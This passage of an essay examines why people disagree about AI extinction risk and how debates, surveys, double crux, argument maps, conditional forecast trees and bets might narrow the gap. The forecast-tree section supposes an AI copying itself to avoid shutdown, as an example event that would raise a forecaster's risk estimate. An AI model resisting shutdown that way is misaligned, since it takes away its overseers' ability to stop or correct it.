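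There are several ways to refuse. One is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be, much as Nordhaus treated a total loss of consumption as less than infinitely bad. In reply to Yudkowsky's original post, Hanson suggested that the probability that you can decide the fate of a vast number of people should fall as that number rises, because very few people can ever be in that position. A third way is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but the answer then depends on how people divide up the risk. Someone who ignores anything below one in a million would ignore a daily risk of 1 in 100 million throughout a century, although the total risk is about 1 in 2,700.

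Price replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the people who worry about it claim probabilities that are "very far from tiny". He is right about what they claim. Few people would call it irrational to insure a house against a risk of 1 in 1,000, and most estimates for AI are higher. But the reply works only on someone who accepts those estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 in 15 million does think the probability is tiny, so the two sides are still disagreeing about how likely the catastrophe is.

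The objection is stronger against some arguments than others. If we count only people now alive, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction means a few hundred expected deaths, and governments deal with risks of that size all the time. The numbers are much larger if we also count everyone who might live later. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, that makes 10^16 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 billion would then save a million lives in expectation. This result depends mostly on an immense number, as the mugger's argument does. Even if the risk itself is 10 percent, a single donation or career may change it by only a tiny amount. Two people can therefore agree that the danger is serious and still disagree about whether the argument for one person trying to reduce it is a kind of mugging.

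### What happens to readers and audiences

Reddit's forum ChangeMyView provides unusually good data on persuasion. People post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. Tan and colleagues (2016) studied more than 18,000 of these discussions in *Winning Arguments*. They found that challengers were more likely to succeed when they had some back-and-forth with the poster, but had almost no chance after about five rounds. The first two people to reply were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth.

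A poster who is convinced by the second reply has little reason to continue, so long exchanges are mostly with people whom the early replies failed to convince. The pattern therefore doesn't show that long exchanges make people stubborn, but it still helps someone decide whether to write a sixth reply. Persuasion may be harder outside ChangeMyView, which attracts people who are willing to change their minds.

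In a public debate, the speakers may care more about the audience than about each other. In 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the leaders of an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the leaders of the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky, who argued that they would, went from 45 votes to 32, and Hanson went from 40 to 33. Hanson was pleased that so many people had become undecided. He had technically won, but he didn't think the win reflected much on him, because the contrarian usually wins such votes.

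At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Support for the motion fell from 67 to 64 percent. The motion set no minimum probability for the threat, so someone who put it at 1 percent and someone who put it at 60 percent could both have voted for it.

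*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey answers from the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people, 89 answered surveys both before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

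| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The rise in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 61 percent of people chose the same range both times. The study had no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI is dangerous may feel some pressure to agree. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and the arguments could have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand. One of the two researchers had also given the talk.

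Even so, the pattern makes sense, because people hearing an argument for the first time have more to learn from it than people who have already taken it into account. This may explain why organisers find public debates worthwhile while the experts on stage keep repeating themselves. The survey can't show whether the newcomers' estimates became more accurate.

### Cruxes and maps

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that teaches reasoning skills, developed a method called double crux. Two people who disagree look for a crux, a point that could change both their minds, and discuss that instead of the original question.

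Ngo and Yudkowsky tried something similar. When Yudkowsky said that getting an AI to solve the safety problem would require operating it in an extremely dangerous way, Ngo replied that this seemed to be a crux for him. They then discussed whether an AI could be brilliant at mathematics without wanting anything in the outside world. That led them to discuss what such an AI would have in common with humans, and by the end of the second conversation they were discussing how quickly AI would improve. At one point Soares suggested that each paraphrase the other, but Yudkowsky said he would find it painful to type out Ngo's position, and they moved on.

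Double crux works best when a view depends on one question. The woman with five arguments for catastrophe has no such question, since giving up any one of them would leave her estimate at 45 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute searched for cruxes more carefully than most debaters could, and the best one it found would close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair's estimates.

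An argument map shows which claims support which conclusions, so people can see the whole dispute at once. Hanson produced something close to one after the 2011 debate. He listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful new insights into the design of minds, a reply to each, and five reasons of his own to think such insights are rare. The dispute is much easier to follow in this list than in the posts from 2008. For example, both men accept that humans came to dominate chimpanzees despite having similar brains. Yudkowsky concludes that small improvements in design can have huge effects, while Hanson thinks humans won because language let them build up knowledge over generations.

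But the list doesn't show how much either man's estimate depends on each reason. Hanson could refute the point about chimpanzees and not know whether he had changed Yudkowsky's estimate by half or by a hundredth. An argument map with numbers would help, but people would have to state a likelihood ratio for every link, and they already find it hard to state one probability.

### Forecast trees

A conditional forecast tree sets out possible future events, the probability of each, and how each would change a forecaster's estimate of some outcome. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI will copy itself to avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 11 percent if it did. In that case, she sees a 40 percent chance that governments will fail to respond by 2035, which would raise her estimate to 25 percent.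 She therefore thinks there is now a 4 percent chance that both events will happen and bring her estimate to 25 percent. Her opponent can fill in the same tree, and they can compare their answers branch by branch.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this approach in *Conditional Trees* (2024). It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change their views, and turned the results into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much they would learn from the answers about extinction caused by AI. On average, the questions that would be answered by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The result is promising, but the group was very small and popular questions are a low standard. If those questions are nearly useless, being nine times as informative may not be enough to bring two people's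 views together.

### Bets

A bet makes people say exactly what they expect and gives them a reason to be honest about it. But someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they're right. One solution is to pay them first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation.

This bet at even odds is also a loan. Doubling over 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5 percent a year, so anyone who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate could accept Yudkowsky's side without believing in any danger. The method is even less useful for very small risks. If we ignore interest, someone who gives extinction a 1 in 1,000 chance should be willing to repay $100.10 for $100 received now, and someone who gives it a 1 in 100,000 chance should be willing to repay $100.001. Their estimates differ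 by a factor of a hundred, but the repayments differ by only about ten cents, which even a slight difference in interest rates would obscure.

People can bet on earlier events instead, if their theories predict different ones. Yudkowsky expected AI to improve in sudden jumps, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected smoother progress. Both views allowed for much the same near future, so the two men had trouble finding anything to bet on. They eventually settled on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent.

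In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this result about twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favours his view by about 2 to 1. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about 67 percent. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's view by only about 1.1 to 1.

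Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, so a forecast of 50 percent would have been better than either of theirs. Christiano could accept that he had underestimated progress in mathematics and still expect AI to improve smoothly. Five independent results as informative as this one, all pointing the same way, would favour one view by 32 to 1. But those results would mainly be evidence about how AI improves, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether AI will kill everyone.
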